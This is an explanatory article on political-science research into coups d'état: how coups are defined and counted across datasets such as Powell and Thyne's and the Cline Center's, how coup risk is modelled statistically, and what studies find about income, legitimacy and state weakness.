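# Empirical research on how war, military defeat and state weakness affect the risk of coups

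## What is a coup, and what does it mean to measure coup risk?

A coup d'état, or coup, is an illegal attempt by soldiers or other members of a government to remove its leader. Political scientists study coups statistically by listing the attempts they can verify, mostly since the Second World War, and testing which conditions tend to come before them. These conditions include poverty, weak institutions, earlier coups and war. The effect of war is hard to isolate. War makes civilian leaders dependent on their army, and defeat can turn that army against them, but a ruler who already fears a coup may also go to war for that reason. Any attempt to separate these possibilities depends on what counts as a coup and how researchers calculate its risk.

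### Perpetrators, target and method

Most recent studies define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites inside the state apparatus to unseat the sitting executive. This definition comes from *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011).

The perpetrators of a coup must belong to the state. Some earlier scholars counted only attempts by the armed forces, but a civilian minister may begin a coup and leave the army to decide whether it succeeds. In Senegal in 1962, Prime Minister Mamadou Dia attempted a coup and failed because he could not win enough support in the military. A list restricted to soldiers would miss failures like his and make coups look more successful than they are. Requiring the perpetrators to belong to the state also separates coups from rebellions, in which armed outsiders fight the government, and from revolutions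 or popular uprisings, in which large numbers of ordinary people act against it. Student protests led South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, to resign in 1960, but this was not a coup. Foreign armies are also outsiders, so Powell and Thyne leave out the Tanzanian army's removal of Idi Amin from Uganda in 1979. They count the overthrow of Iran's prime minister Mohammad Mosaddeq in 1953 because Iranians carried it out, even though the CIA backed them.

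A coup must target the chief executive. Soldiers or police who defy their superiors over food, pay or conditions commit a mutiny, as some Nepalese police did over inferior rations. Officers can even force a cabinet to resign without staging a coup, as the Argentine military did in 1959, when President Arturo Frondizi stayed in office.

A mutiny and a coup can look much alike while the fighting is still going on. On 29 August 2026, soldiers in Niger's capital fought forces loyal to the country's military ruler, General Abdourahamane Tchiani. A report in The National, *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026), called this a mutiny. But the soldiers also attacked the presidential palace and the state television station, according to allAfrica's *Emmanuel Macron sous le feu des accusations de l'aes* (2026), and these are the usual targets of people trying to take power. Powell and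 Thyne tentatively listed the event as a coup attempt on their data page the same day. A 2025 rebellion at Niger's Termit garrison is easier to classify. Soldiers there rebelled over poor living conditions and short supplies and detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate, according to the political scientist Salah Ben Hammou in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026). This was a serious breach of the chain of command, but the soldiers' grievance was about conditions at the garrison, not about who governed the country.

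To count as a coup attempt, an act must be illegal and visible. A Thai general's blunt advice to Prime Minister Somchai to step down in 2008 does not count, because it was lawful political pressure. An attempt need not be violent, and most coups are bloodless. Plots and rumours are excluded, partly because the international press often misses them and partly because governments invent them to justify repression.

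A ruler who unlawfully extends his own power does not meet the definition, because he is already the executive. In Syria in 1962, for example, Khaled el-Azm became premier by a vote of confidence, then dissolved parliament and ruled by decree. Powell and Thyne removed 52 such events, often called self-coups or *autogolpes*, from their list of candidate coups. Zhu (2024), in *Autocoups Redefined*, uses the term "autocoup" more narrowly, for cases in which an incumbent manipulates institutions to prolong his time in office.

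### Attempt, success and loss of office

Powell and Thyne count a coup attempt as successful if the perpetrators seize power and hold it for at least seven days. The Soviet officials who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 kept him from power for only three days, so their coup failed. Powell and Thyne concede that the one-week threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They considered asking whether the plotters had installed a government of their own choosing, but that would require knowing what the plotters wanted. For example, the officers who took power in Mauritania in 2005 organised elections and barred members of the military from standing. Marshall and Marshall (2019), in *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2018 Codebook*, set the threshold at one month, so they would count a junta that lasts ten days as a failure, while Powell and Thyne would count it as a success.

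Leaders also lose office in many ways that involve no coup. General Leopoldo Galtieri resigned as head of Argentina's military government in June 1982 after losing the Falklands War to Britain. General Yahya Khan gave up the presidency of Pakistan in December 1971 after India defeated his forces. Marshall and Marshall record both as resignations due to poor performance or loss of authority. Evidence that defeated leaders lose office more often therefore does not show that defeat makes coups more likely. Studies of lost office also miss failed coups, which make up about half of all attempts, when the leader stays in office.

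| Event | Coup attempt? | Successful coup? | Did the leader lose office? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 1953 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Soviet Union, August 1991 | Yes | No | No, he returned after three days |
| Uganda, 1979 | No, foreign invasion | No | Yes |
| Argentina, June 1982 | No, resignation after defeat | No | Yes |

### Motives, opportunities and structural causes

Coup risk means the probability of a coup attempt, whether or not it succeeds. Belkin and Schofer (2003) use the term this way in *Toward a Structural Understanding of Coup Risk*, where they try to explain what makes one country more vulnerable than another even when neither is having coups.

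Older work distinguished officers' motives for a coup, such as a grievance over promotion or contempt for the government, from the opportunities that let them act. The political scientist Samuel Finer named three opportunities: civilian dependence on the armed forces in wartime, domestic crises such as civil wars or power vacuums, and the popularity of the military. The strategist Edward Luttwak listed preconditions for a coup: only a small part of the population takes part in politics, no foreign power can thwart the plot, and state institutions are concentrated in one political centre that a small force can take.

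Belkin and Schofer found the idea of opportunity too coarse. Officers may lack an opportunity because courts, parties, unions and the press are strong, or because the ruler watches and divides them. They therefore distinguished structural causes from triggers. A structural cause is a slowly changing condition, deeply embedded in the political system, that makes coups possible. One is the regime's legitimacy, which usually takes years to build. A trigger is a short-term crisis that affects when a coup happens. Officers' personal grievances count as triggers because they can flare up suddenly. Belkin and Schofer compare structural causes to cholesterol, which raises the long-term risk of a heart attack, and triggers to jogging or a stressful event, which may bring on a particular attack.

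In their account, a trigger cannot produce a coup without structural causes, though this is closer to an assumption than a finding. Of 21 causes they collected from the literature, they classed seven as triggers, nine as structural and five, including war or military defeat, as both. A defeat may drive officers to act within weeks, and it may also discredit a government for a decade. A study that covers only the year after a defeat will therefore miss much of the slower effect.

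A country can go decades without a successful coup and still be at high risk of one. When Belkin and Schofer wrote, neither Syria nor France had seen a successful coup for more than thirty years (Syria's last was in 1970 and France's in 1958), yet any specialist would have called Syria the riskier country. The structural causes of coups were absent in France but persisted in Syria, where the Assad government held plotters off by coup-proofing, meaning measures that reduce the willingness or ability of a ruler's own forces to overthrow him. It used patronage to secure loyalty, filled the forces with men from favoured groups, and split them into rival organisations that checked one another. In the 1950s and 1960s, before these measures took hold, Syria had been a prime example of a country with frequent coups.

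Measuring risk by counting recent coups gives Assad's Syria and France the same score, and misses vulnerable countries that have not yet had a coup. Belkin and Schofer instead built an index from the strength of civil society, legitimacy and past coups. Other researchers still have to infer risk from coup attempts, because they cannot observe it directly.

### From a list of coups to a probability

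Most studies start by dividing history into country-years, so that Spain in 1969 is one observation and Spain in 1970 is another. For each observation, the researcher records whether a coup attempt took place, along with the conditions being studied, such as income per head, the type of regime, and whether the country has recently been at war. Belkin and Schofer assembled 5,463 such observations for 167 states between 1960 and 2000. At least one coup or attempt occurred in 290 of them, or about 5.3%.

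Because the outcome has only two values, researchers usually fit a logistic regression. This is a statistical model of the odds of an event, meaning the probability *p* that it happens divided by the probability that it does not:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is a measured condition, and each *b* is the change in the logarithm of the odds when that condition rises by one unit and the others stay the same. Raising the number *e* to the power *b* gives the odds ratio, the factor by which the odds multiply, so a *b* of 0.69 doubles the odds. Using the logarithm of the odds keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1, which a straight line fitted to the probability itself would not do.

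The other conditions in the equation are control variables. Suppose that poor countries fight more wars and also have more coups. Countries at war would then have more coups than countries at peace even if war had no effect on coups, so the researcher includes income to compare countries that are about equally poor. Belkin and Schofer controlled for income, region, military or civilian rule, domestic unrest, conflict in the region, and any war in the past ten years. They also added a term for each country, called a random effect, because Spain in 1970 resembles Spain in 1969 in ways that no list of variables captures. Researchers can control only for what someone has measured, and nobody has yearly figures on officers' grievances for every country.

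Some published results are odds and others are probabilities, and readers easily confuse the two. In an invented country where the risk of a coup attempt is 5% a year, the odds are 1 to 19. If a war doubles the odds to 2 to 19, the probability rises to 2 in 21, or about 9.5%. If the war instead raises the probability by 82%, it becomes 9.1%, whereas an 82% rise in the odds would make it 8.7%. The differences are small because coups are rare. From a starting probability of 50%, doubling the odds gives 67%, while doubling the probability gives 100%.

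The example also shows that a large relative rise can leave a small absolute risk. An 82% increase from 5% adds only about four percentage points, and at 9.1% a country still gets through ten years in eleven without an attempt. In a stable country that starts at 0.5%, the same relative increase raises the risk to 0.91%. Small yearly risks do add up, however. If each year is independent of the others, a constant 5% risk gives a 40% chance of at least one attempt over ten years, and a constant 9.1% gives 61%. These figures are for attempts, so if half of attempts succeed, the yearly chance of a successful coup is only about half as large.

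### Reverse causation and selection effects

Even in a well-controlled study, the risk of a coup may cause the condition that is supposed to explain it. Some scholars of war argue that leaders who fear a coup provoke foreign conflicts to rally the country behind them, and Belkin and Schofer cite work that traces the Falklands crisis partly to fears of a coup inside Argentina's ruling junta. The war came before the leader's fall, but trouble within the junta may have preceded both. Yearly data make the problem worse, because a researcher who knows only the year of a riot cannot tell whether it came before that year's coup or in response to it. Researchers commonly address this by measuring each condition in the year before the outcome. This establishes the order of the recorded events, but it does not help when a ruler sees a plot coming and acts on his fear a year ahead.

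Because of selection effects, recorded coup attempts are not a random sample of the conspiracies that officers considered. Plotters who fail risk prison or death, so they tend to act when they expect to win. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all conspiracies have a 90% chance of success and half have a 60% chance, and that plotters act only if their chance is at least 50%. All of them act, and 75% succeed. Now the ruler creates a rival guard force that cuts every plotter's chance by a third, to 60% and 40%. Only the stronger group still acts, and 60% of its attempts succeed. The guard has lowered the average conspiracy's chance by 25 points, from 75% to 50%, but the recorded success rate has fallen by only 15 points. The guard has also halved the number of attempts, which would not be visible in a study that covers only attempts.

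## How do researchers count coups, and how far do the counts agree?

Researchers compile lists of coups from newspapers, histories and one another's work. Their lists agree fairly well about successful military coups, because a change of government is hard to miss, but much less about failed attempts and plots. Coup risk includes the risk of failed attempts, so these disagreements affect any claim that war raises coup risk.

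### How Powell and Thyne built their list

Powell and Thyne merged 14 earlier datasets, which together held 2,141 possible coups between 1950 and 2006. Combining duplicate entries left 1,259 events. Two or more of the earlier researchers agreed on the exact date and outcome of 377 of these, which made them easy to confirm in historical records. Powell and Thyne could confirm only 73 of the other 882. A search of major news media up to 2010 produced seven more, for a total of 457 coup attempts, 227 of them successful.

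They therefore rejected almost two-thirds of the candidates. They found no evidence that anything had happened in 171 cases, and in another 167 nobody had openly tried to take power. In October 2000, for example, Haiti's government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot that never led to an attempt. A further 153 cases were rebel fighting. When the FMLN, a guerrilla movement in El Salvador, launched its first major offensive in 1981, its leaders urged soldiers to defect, but no part of the government joined them. The rest included self-coups, lawful removals, popular protests and foreign invasions.

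Most of the rejected events fitted the definition used by the researcher who had recorded them, so a rejection did not always mean that the earlier researcher had made a mistake. Powell and Thyne rejected 141 of the 362 events they took from Belkin and Schofer's data, more than half of them because the entry lacked a day or month and they could not tell which of several coups in the same year it referred to.

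The 457 attempts took place in 94 states, and more than two-thirds of them were in Africa and the Americas.

| Region | Attempts, 1950–2010 | Share of all attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 169 | 37% | 51.5% |
| Americas | 145 | 32% | 48.3% |
| Middle East | 72 | 16% | 45.8% |
| Asia | 59 | 13% | 55.9% |
| Europe | 12 | 3% | 33.3% |

Coup attempts were most frequent in the mid-1960s and then declined overall, with smaller peaks in the mid-1970s and early 1990s. Twelve coups succeeded in 1963 and another 12 in 1966. The success rate peaked around 1970 and 1980, fell until about 2000, and then rose. From 2003 to 2010, 12 of the 18 attempts succeeded. Powell and Thyne drew attention to this rise, but 18 attempts are too few to show much. If each attempt had an even chance of success, at least 12 of 18 would succeed about 12% of the time.

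### What the other lists contain

*Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015 Codebook* (Marshall and Marshall 2016) defines a coup as a forceful seizure of executive office by a faction within the ruling or political elite. The seizure must also substantially change leadership and policy. The dataset leaves out countries with fewer than 500,000 people, so it omits the 1977 coup in the Seychelles, which Powell and Thyne count. It sorts events into successful coups, failed attempts, plots the authorities discovered, and alleged plots. Marshall and Marshall are confident that their list of successes is complete, less confident about failures, and least confident about plots.

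The largest list is the *Coup d'État Project* of the Cline Center, a research institute at the University of Illinois. It contains 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026: 472 "realized" (successful) coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. The Cline Center requires at least two sources for each event and records who started it, with categories for rebels as well as soldiers. It also marks some events as "auto-coups", its term for self-coups. This breadth helps explain why the list has nearly twice as many successes as Powell and Thyne's list.

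Two other groups classified coups by type. In *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021) introduced the Coup Agency and Mechanisms dataset, which covers 1950 to 2017. They include only attempts by officers of the regular armed forces, and they require the plotters to hold power for ten days. They separate "elite officers", who already have a share of political power, from "combat officers", who do not. Defence ministers, heads of the armed services and members of a ruling junta count as elite officers.

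The distinction between elite and combat officer coups depends more on political position than on rank. A general took part in Egypt's 1952 coup, but its leader was Colonel Gamal Abdel Nasser, then a political outsider, so Albrecht and colleagues class it as a combat officer coup. In 1954 Nasser was still a colonel but now sat in the junta, so they class his move against General Naguib as an elite officer coup. The political scientist Erica De Bruin sorts plotters by rank alone. The two datasets share 381 coups. Among these, 49 that Albrecht and colleagues class as combat officer coups included a general, and 40 that they class as elite officer coups did not, so the two methods conflict in almost a quarter of cases. A researcher studying whether defeat turns generals or junior officers against a government could therefore get different answers depending on the dataset.

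Chin, Carter and Wright (2021), in *The Varieties of Coups D'état*, classify coups by what the plotters wanted to change. Their Colpus dataset separates "leader reshuffling" coups, which replace the leader but preserve the ruling coalition, from "regime change" coups, which significantly alter the coalition. The difference may matter for research on war, because generals who blame a president for a lost campaign can remove him and keep the rest of the government, while officers outside the ruling group may use the same defeat to overthrow all of it. A single count of coups combines the two types, even though they may have different causes. Chin and colleagues found, for instance, that poverty predicts only regime change coups.

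### Similar totals, different events

Albrecht and colleagues compared their totals with those of five other datasets, including De Bruin's and one by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. The Cline Center figures come from an older version of its dataset and cover only military coups.

| Dataset | Years | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | 1950–2017 | 475 | 235 | 49% |
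| Albrecht and colleagues | 1950–2017 | 477 | 229 | 48% |
| Marshall and Marshall | 1950–2017 | 530 | 210 | 40% |
| De Bruin | 1950–2017 | 409 | 207 | 51% |
| Singh | 1950–2000 | 471 | 238 | 51% |
| Cline Center, military coups | 1946–2005 | 511 | 227 | 44% |

The four datasets that cover 1950 to 2017 agree more closely on the number of successful coups (207 to 235) than on the number of failed ones (202 to 320). Marshall and Marshall's one-month rule explains part of the gap, because it turns some short-lived successes into failures, but they also list more attempts than anyone else. A supplement to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* (2017) reviews Powell and Thyne's events case by case. It has a section for failed attempts missing from their list but none for missing successes, which fits the same pattern.

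Datasets with nearly equal totals can also disagree about individual events. Albrecht and colleagues list only two more attempts than Powell and Thyne, but they dropped 34 of Powell and Thyne's events and added 37 of their own. About one in seven of the events across the two lists therefore appears in only one of them. Albrecht and colleagues dropped events because they could not verify who the plotters were, because soldiers had mutinied without trying to take power, or because civilians had led the attempt.

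The lists are also not independent of one another. Powell and Thyne drew on an early version of Marshall and Marshall's data, and Marshall and Marshall later added cases from Powell and Thyne. The Cline Center began with Marshall and Marshall's list, among others, and later added Powell and Thyne's events. Albrecht and colleagues started from both lists. When two of these datasets contain the same coup, one may have taken it from the other. Finding the same result in several datasets is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if each team had searched the historical record separately.

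### Revisions and a disputed case

Researchers keep revising these lists long after the events. In February 2026 the Cline Center added 67 events in version 2.2.1 of its data. It found 47 of them by examining Colpus and the other 20 in its annual review of possible new coups. A year earlier, version 2.2.0 had added 94 events, 66 of them from candidates that Powell and Thyne had discarded. Most of the additions in these two versions therefore came from re-examining other researchers' lists.

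The two revisions raised the Cline Center's total from 1,000 to 1,161. The version before them listed 443 successful coups, 352 failed attempts and 205 conspiracies. Successes then rose by 29, failed attempts by 56 and conspiracies by 76, so failed attempts and conspiracies account for more than four-fifths of the increase. Anyone who compared the two versions without reading the notes might conclude that plotters had become much more active.

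The Cline Center also reclassifies events already on the list. It moved a Brazilian event of December 2022 from attempted coup to conspiracy, and in 2025 it revised its entry for a Brazilian coup of 1945. Version 2.2.1 mistakenly labelled an event in Guinea-Bissau on 26 November 2025 a conspiracy, although officers had deposed the president. The Center corrected this a week later.

Mistakes like that are easy to fix, but some disagreements come from the definitions. On 6 January 2021, supporters of President Donald Trump stormed the United States Capitol while Congress was certifying his election defeat. Powell and Thyne's rules don't count this as a coup attempt, because the plotters must try to unseat the sitting executive, and Trump was president until 20 January. The rules also exclude it as a self-coup if Trump was trying to stay in office unlawfully, or as the work of people mostly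 outside the state if the crowd acted on its own.

The Cline Center reached the opposite result because it includes self-coups. It labels the event both a "dissident coup" and an "auto-coup", although it accidentally dropped the "dissident coup" label from a December 2022 version and restored it a week later. The two lists define coups differently, so more evidence about that day would not make them agree. Powell and Thyne's rule is better for studying whether armies overthrow their leaders, because a leader's attempt to keep power probably has different causes. A study of unlawful seizures of power in general would need the Cline Center's broader list.

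### Coups since 2020

According to The Hindu, Powell and Thyne's list included 490 coup attempts by July 2023, 244 of them successful. VOA's *By The Numbers* put the total at 492 that October. The Hindu counted 14 attempts between January 2020 and July 2023, compared with 22 in the 2010s. The rate rose from about two a year to about four, but remained well below the average of seven or eight between 1950 and 2010.

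The table below lists the coups and coup attempts since 2020 named in news reports and regional surveys. For 2021 it shows seven attempts, six of them in Africa, which matches The Hindu's count from Powell and Thyne's data. Up to July 2023, it includes 13 of the 14 in their data. The 2024 and 2025 entries come from press reports, including ADF's on the failed attempt in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The 2026 entry for Niger comes from an announcement by Powell and Thyne.

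| Year | Successful | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Mali | |
| 2021 | Myanmar, Chad, Mali, Guinea, Sudan (October) | Niger, Sudan (September) |
| 2022 | Burkina Faso (January and September) | Guinea-Bissau, São Tomé and Príncipe |
| 2023 | Niger, Gabon | |
| 2024 | | Democratic Republic of the Congo |
| 2025 | Madagascar, Guinea-Bissau | Benin |
| 2026 | | Niger (tentative) |

If Powell and Thyne count all five events since October 2023, their total is now at least 497. That figure may change, because in August 2026 they announced larger updates that would lead to "substantial revisions".

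Sources disagree even on the number of recent successful coups. allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* gave 11 successful military takeovers in Africa between 2020 and December 2025, while a list in Modern Ghana's *Africa coups* gave ten. They differ over Chad, where the army installed President Idriss Déby's son after Déby died in April 2021 following fighting with rebels. Powell and Thyne appear to count this as a coup, since Noon Post reports that their data show four successful African coups in 2021, and the total reaches four only if Chad is included. But Marshall and Marshall exclude transfers of office that follow a ruler's death, so Chad is a doubtful case under their rules. The counts of failed coups vary more. allAfrica gave five in Africa since 2020 and Noon Post gave seven, while the table above has six up to the end of 2025.

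### Errors that matter for findings about war

If mistakes in a list of coups are equally common in war and peace, they mostly make a real effect of war on coup risk harder to detect. Mistakes that are more common in wartime are worse, because they can make war appear to affect coup risk when it doesn't, or hide a real effect.

A government at war may have more reason to invent plots, since it can present its critics as traitors. If so, counting plots will make war appear to raise coup risk even where no officer has conspired. Powell and Thyne avoid most of this problem by requiring a visible attempt. Users of the Cline Center's data can do the same by leaving out conspiracies, which make up almost a quarter of the events in the dataset.

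Researchers can also miss a coup attempt if it fails and nobody outside the government hears of it. Powell and Thyne checked for this by examining the candidate events for which they had found no evidence. If their mainly Western news sources had missed coups in some regions or decades, these unconfirmed events should have clustered there. They were somewhat more common in regions that Western media cover least, but neither the regional differences nor the trend over time was statistically significant.

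The test is only partly reassuring, because it cannot detect attempts that every earlier researcher missed. It also compares regions and decades rather than countries at war and countries at peace. Wartime censorship could hide failed attempts and make war look safer for rulers than it is, but war may also attract foreign reporters who notice attempts that would otherwise be missed. The error could therefore run in either direction, and it affects studies of attempts much more than studies of successful coups.

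Researchers can also record the same fighting as both a civil war and a coup. The conflict dataset of Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo includes internal fighting that kills at least 25 people in battle, which a violent coup can do. Powell and Thyne found 38 events in this dataset that were really coups, and four more in the Correlates of War data on internal conflicts. A study that combines such data with a list of coups to test whether civil war leads to coups will count some events as both cause and effect.

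An invented example shows how much this can distort a result. Suppose that coups occur in 5% of country-years whether or not there is a civil war, with 10 coups in 200 country-years of civil war and 90 in 1,800 of peace. If ten of the peacetime coups were bloody enough for conflict researchers to record them as civil wars, the data would show 20 coups in 210 country-years of civil war (9.5%) and 80 in 1,790 of peace (4.5%). Civil war would appear to double the risk of a coup even though it had no effect.

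Older lists of coups contain the reverse mistake, counting some rebel fighting as coups. Such fighting accounted for 43% of the events that Powell and Thyne rejected from one Latin American dataset and a third of those rejected from another widely used list. This mistake also makes civil wars and coups seem more closely connected than they are. Powell and Thyne left these events out of their own data, and they advise researchers who study civil war to exclude coups from the conflict data or control for them. Measuring conflict in the year before the coup also helps, because the same fighting then cannot count as both cause and effect.

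Wars between states are harder to confuse with coups, but exact dates matter more. Powell and Thyne give the day of each attempt, so researchers can tell whether it came before or after a defeat. Several older datasets gave only the year.

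## Are poor and weakly governed states more prone to coups?

Poor countries have had more coups than rich ones, but they also tend to have weaker institutions, more unrest and less stable economies, and any of these could be the cause. Researchers have good evidence that bad economic years raise coup risk, but they disagree about whether a low level of income does too. They have rarely measured state capacity, meaning a government's ability to tax, administer and enforce its decisions across its territory.

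### Income

The best-known study of poverty and coups is *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power* (Londregan and Poole 1990), which combined political records with income estimates for 121 countries between 1950 and 1982. Londregan and Poole modelled coups and growth together to separate the effect of poverty on coups from the effect of coups on growth, which a simple comparison of rich and poor countries could not do. They found that low income significantly raised the likelihood of a successful coup, but found little evidence that coups slowed later growth. They concluded that even a dictator who cares nothing for his people has good reason to promote growth, because a weak economy may lead to his overthrow.

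According to an essay in The Globalist that apparently describes this study, the probability of a successful coup falls by 40% to 70% with each doubling of income per head, depending on the region. At those rates, a 6% yearly risk would fall to between 1.8% and 3.6% if a country's income per head doubled.

Belkin and Schofer later fitted almost the same model to 144 countries between 1960 and 2000 and found a smaller effect. Their coefficient on the logarithm of income was −0.412, so doubling income cuts the odds of a coup by about 25%. A country eight times as rich as another would have odds about 58% lower, so a yearly risk of 5% would fall to about 2.2%. The model also controls for the number of coups in the previous ten years. If poverty helped to cause those earlier coups, the estimated effect of past coups includes part of the effect of poverty.

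Coup risk differs greatly between regions even among countries with similar incomes. In the same model, the odds of a coup were about four times as high in a South American country as in an equally rich country in the comparison regions, mainly Asia and the Middle East.

### An index of weak institutions

Belkin and Schofer chose the components of their index of coup risk from the nine causes that they had classed as purely structural. Each component needed a convincing mechanism, data for every country, and a statistically significant correlation with coups. They left out wealth because earlier research suggested that growing richer led to more coups in very poor countries but fewer in moderately wealthy ones. Only the strength of civil society, the legitimacy of the regime and a recent history of coups met all the requirements.

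Civil society, meaning organisations outside the state such as unions, parties and professional associations, can make a country ungovernable for people who seize power. In Germany in 1920, workers' councils answered the Kapp Putsch, a right-wing coup, with a general strike, and the coup collapsed. When an army garrison in Bolivia rebelled in October 1979, the main labour federation organised strikes that forced the troops back to barracks. Belkin and Schofer could not count such organisations in every country, so they used the logarithm of the number of memberships in international nongovernmental organisations as a proxy. In 1995 this proxy had a correlation of 0.81 with a measure of domestic professional and scientific associations.

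They define legitimacy as the degree to which citizens, elites and organisations agree that the state has the right to make rules, and measure it with two five-point scales. One records how freely people can compete for office and promote rival policies, and the other records whether stable, lasting political groups exist. The recent-coup variable equals 1 if a coup succeeded in the past ten years and 0 otherwise.

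These quantities have different units, so Belkin and Schofer converted each into a z-score, the distance from the average in standard deviations:

*z* = (value − average) / standard deviation

They then reversed the signs of civil society and legitimacy, so that a higher number always means more risk, and added the parts:

coup risk = −*z*(civil society) − *z*(legitimacy) + *z*(recent coup)

The average country-year scores about zero. France averaged −4.0 between 1960 and 2000, and North Yemen averaged 4.1. Belkin and Schofer divided their 5,463 country-years into quarters by score.

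| Quarter of the index | Country-years | Coups and attempts | Country-years with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 1,366 | 7 | 0.4% |
| Second | 1,365 | 46 | 3.1% |
| Third | 1,363 | 76 | 5.0% |
| Highest risk | 1,369 | 198 | 12.7% |

The highest quarter had 28 times as many coups and attempts as the lowest. Even in the highest quarter, seven in eight country-years had no coup or attempt. Of the 103 states that spent at least a year in the highest quarter, 33 had no coup or attempt in the whole period.

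The contrast partly results from how the index was constructed. Belkin and Schofer chose the components because they correlated with coups, so the index was bound to correlate with coups too. One component is a record of earlier coups, and a successful coup in the past ten years adds about 2.4 points to the index, more than one standard deviation. A country with a long run of coups will therefore be placed in the highest quarter because of its earlier coups, and its later coups will then add to that quarter's total.

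The index still predicts coups among countries with similar incomes and similar numbers of recent coups, which is a stricter test. When Belkin and Schofer added it to the Londregan and Poole model, a rise of one standard deviation in the index nearly doubled the odds of a coup. The civil society and legitimacy scores therefore add information that a count of past coups lacks.

Adding the index also reduced the apparent effect of income, with a doubling of income now cutting the odds of a coup by about 15% instead of 25%. Some of what looks like an effect of poverty may come from weak civil society and contested government. It is unclear from the data how much, because the civil society measure has a correlation of 0.63 with wealth. People in rich countries can more easily afford to join international organisations, so the measure may partly reflect income.

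The index also ranks some regions wrongly. Africa had the highest average score (1.30, against 0.37 for South America), but South America had more coups and attempts per country-year (0.12, against 0.09 for Africa).

### Is this the same as state weakness?

Other scholars have used the terms "state strength" and "state capacity" for what Belkin and Schofer call legitimacy. Belkin and Schofer avoided the word "strength" because the claim that strong states have few coups is close to circular. If a state counts as strong partly because its soldiers obey it, then having few coups is part of the definition of strength.

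Their index also measures something different from state capacity. A one-party government that bans all opposition gets the lowest score for political competition, even if it collects taxes efficiently and controls every village. A government with free elections and a weak civil service can score well. The results therefore show that coups are rare where society is well organised and politics is open and settled, but they do not establish whether coups are also rare where the state administers effectively.

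State capacity could both lower and raise the risk of a coup. An effective government may be better at detecting plots, but it also delivers more revenue to whoever controls it, which makes it more valuable to seize.

### Three million equations

By the 2010s researchers had proposed about a hundred causes of coups, and each study controlled for a different selection of them. Authors could therefore, deliberately or not, choose controls that made their favoured cause look important. Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D'État?*, tested whether 66 of the proposed causes still predicted coup attempts when the controls changed. They used Powell and Thyne's list of coups and monthly data for 164 countries from 1952 to 2011.

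They used a method called extreme bounds analysis. They reviewed 42 earlier studies and picked the seven variables that appeared most often: income per head, economic growth in the previous year, democracy, whether the country had ever had a coup, and three terms for the time since the last one. They kept these seven in every equation and added every combination of up to three of the other 59 variables, which gave about 34,000 equations. To test one of those 59, such as inflation, they kept it alongside the seven and tried every combination of up to three of the remaining 58. Across two versions of the analysis, they estimated more than three million equations.

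The test measured how much of the distribution of each factor's estimated effects lay on one side of zero. A result of 50% means the factor is as likely to raise coup risk as to lower it, depending on the controls. A factor counted as robust if the figure exceeded 90%. The original test was much stricter, because a single contrary equation could disqualify a factor.

One version adjusts for average differences between regions, so it mainly compares countries with their neighbours. The other adjusts for average differences between countries, so it compares each country only with itself at other times. The table gives the share of the distribution on one side of zero for the factors that passed in both versions, and for income and democracy, which failed in both.

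| Factor | Association with coup risk | Within regions | Within countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government crises | Higher | 99% | 99% |
| Economic growth, previous year | Lower | 96% | 93% |
| Political stability and absence of violence | Lower | 94% | 95% |
| Purges | Higher | 94% | 95% |
| Repression | Higher | 93% | 92% |
| Population growth | Lower | 93% | 95% |
| Secure property rights | Lower | 91% | 95% |
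| Share of democracies in the region | Lower | 90% | 91% |
| Income per head | Not robust | 70% | 80% |
| Democracy | Not robust | 62% | 53% |

General strikes and past coups were also associated with coup risk within regions. Within countries, civil war, riots, a small population and a long-lasting regime were associated with higher coup risk.

Gassebner and colleagues found that governments that repressed their citizens faced more coup attempts. They had expected repression to deter plotters by making failure more dangerous. They also found that population growth was associated with lower coup risk, whereas they had expected it to raise the risk by straining a country's resources, as a 1974 study of Africa had found.

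It is doubtful whether purges and government crises cause coups. Gassebner and colleagues measured both in the same calendar year as the coup, so a purge may have been a response to the coup or to the fear of one. They measured growth in the year before, so that result is less open to this doubt.

### Why income failed the test

Gassebner and colleagues warn that a factor can fail their test and still cause coups. This warning should be taken seriously for income, partly because many of the added factors may be ways in which poverty leads to coups. For example, if poor countries have more coups because their citizens riot more often, an equation that controls for riots will remove part of the effect of poverty. Most of the equations include two or three such controls.

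Income also changes slowly. Niger is much poorer than France, but comparing Niger with itself ten years earlier leaves out that gap. Comparing countries only with others in their region likewise leaves out the broad income gap between Europe and Africa.

The studies also measure different outcomes. Londregan and Poole studied the overthrow of governments, while Gassebner and colleagues counted every coup attempt. Poverty predicts only regime-change coups in Chin and colleagues' data, so counting all attempts together would weaken its estimated effect.

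These differences help reconcile the results. Poor countries have more coups, and Belkin and Schofer still found an effect of income after adding their index. But low income is of little use in predicting which of two neighbouring countries will have a coup, or when a particular country will have one.

### The missing measures of capacity

Gassebner and colleagues drew their 66 factors from the earlier literature, and none directly measures the quality of the civil service or control of territory. Taxes appear only in an index of the size of government, which also covers public spending and state-owned enterprises. Neither this index nor government consumption passed the test. These results are weak evidence about state capacity, because a large government can still be unable to enforce its decisions.

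Of the factors that successfully predicted coups, the closest to a measure of weak government is an index of legal structure and the security of property rights. A one-point improvement in a country's score was associated with a monthly coup risk about 0.18 percentage points lower, or roughly two percentage points over a year. Gassebner and colleagues suggest that taking over the state is more profitable where the government can seize property at will, and that property owners may support the removal of a ruler who threatens them. However, the property rights data cover less than a third as many observations as the income data, and good courts may result from stable government as well as contribute to it.

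In a 2014 article that Gassebner and colleagues discuss, Slater, Smith and Nair argued that democracies break down because their states are weak, and that economic conditions matter less. Their argument is about democratic breakdown, which can happen without a coup, and it does not cover coups against dictators.

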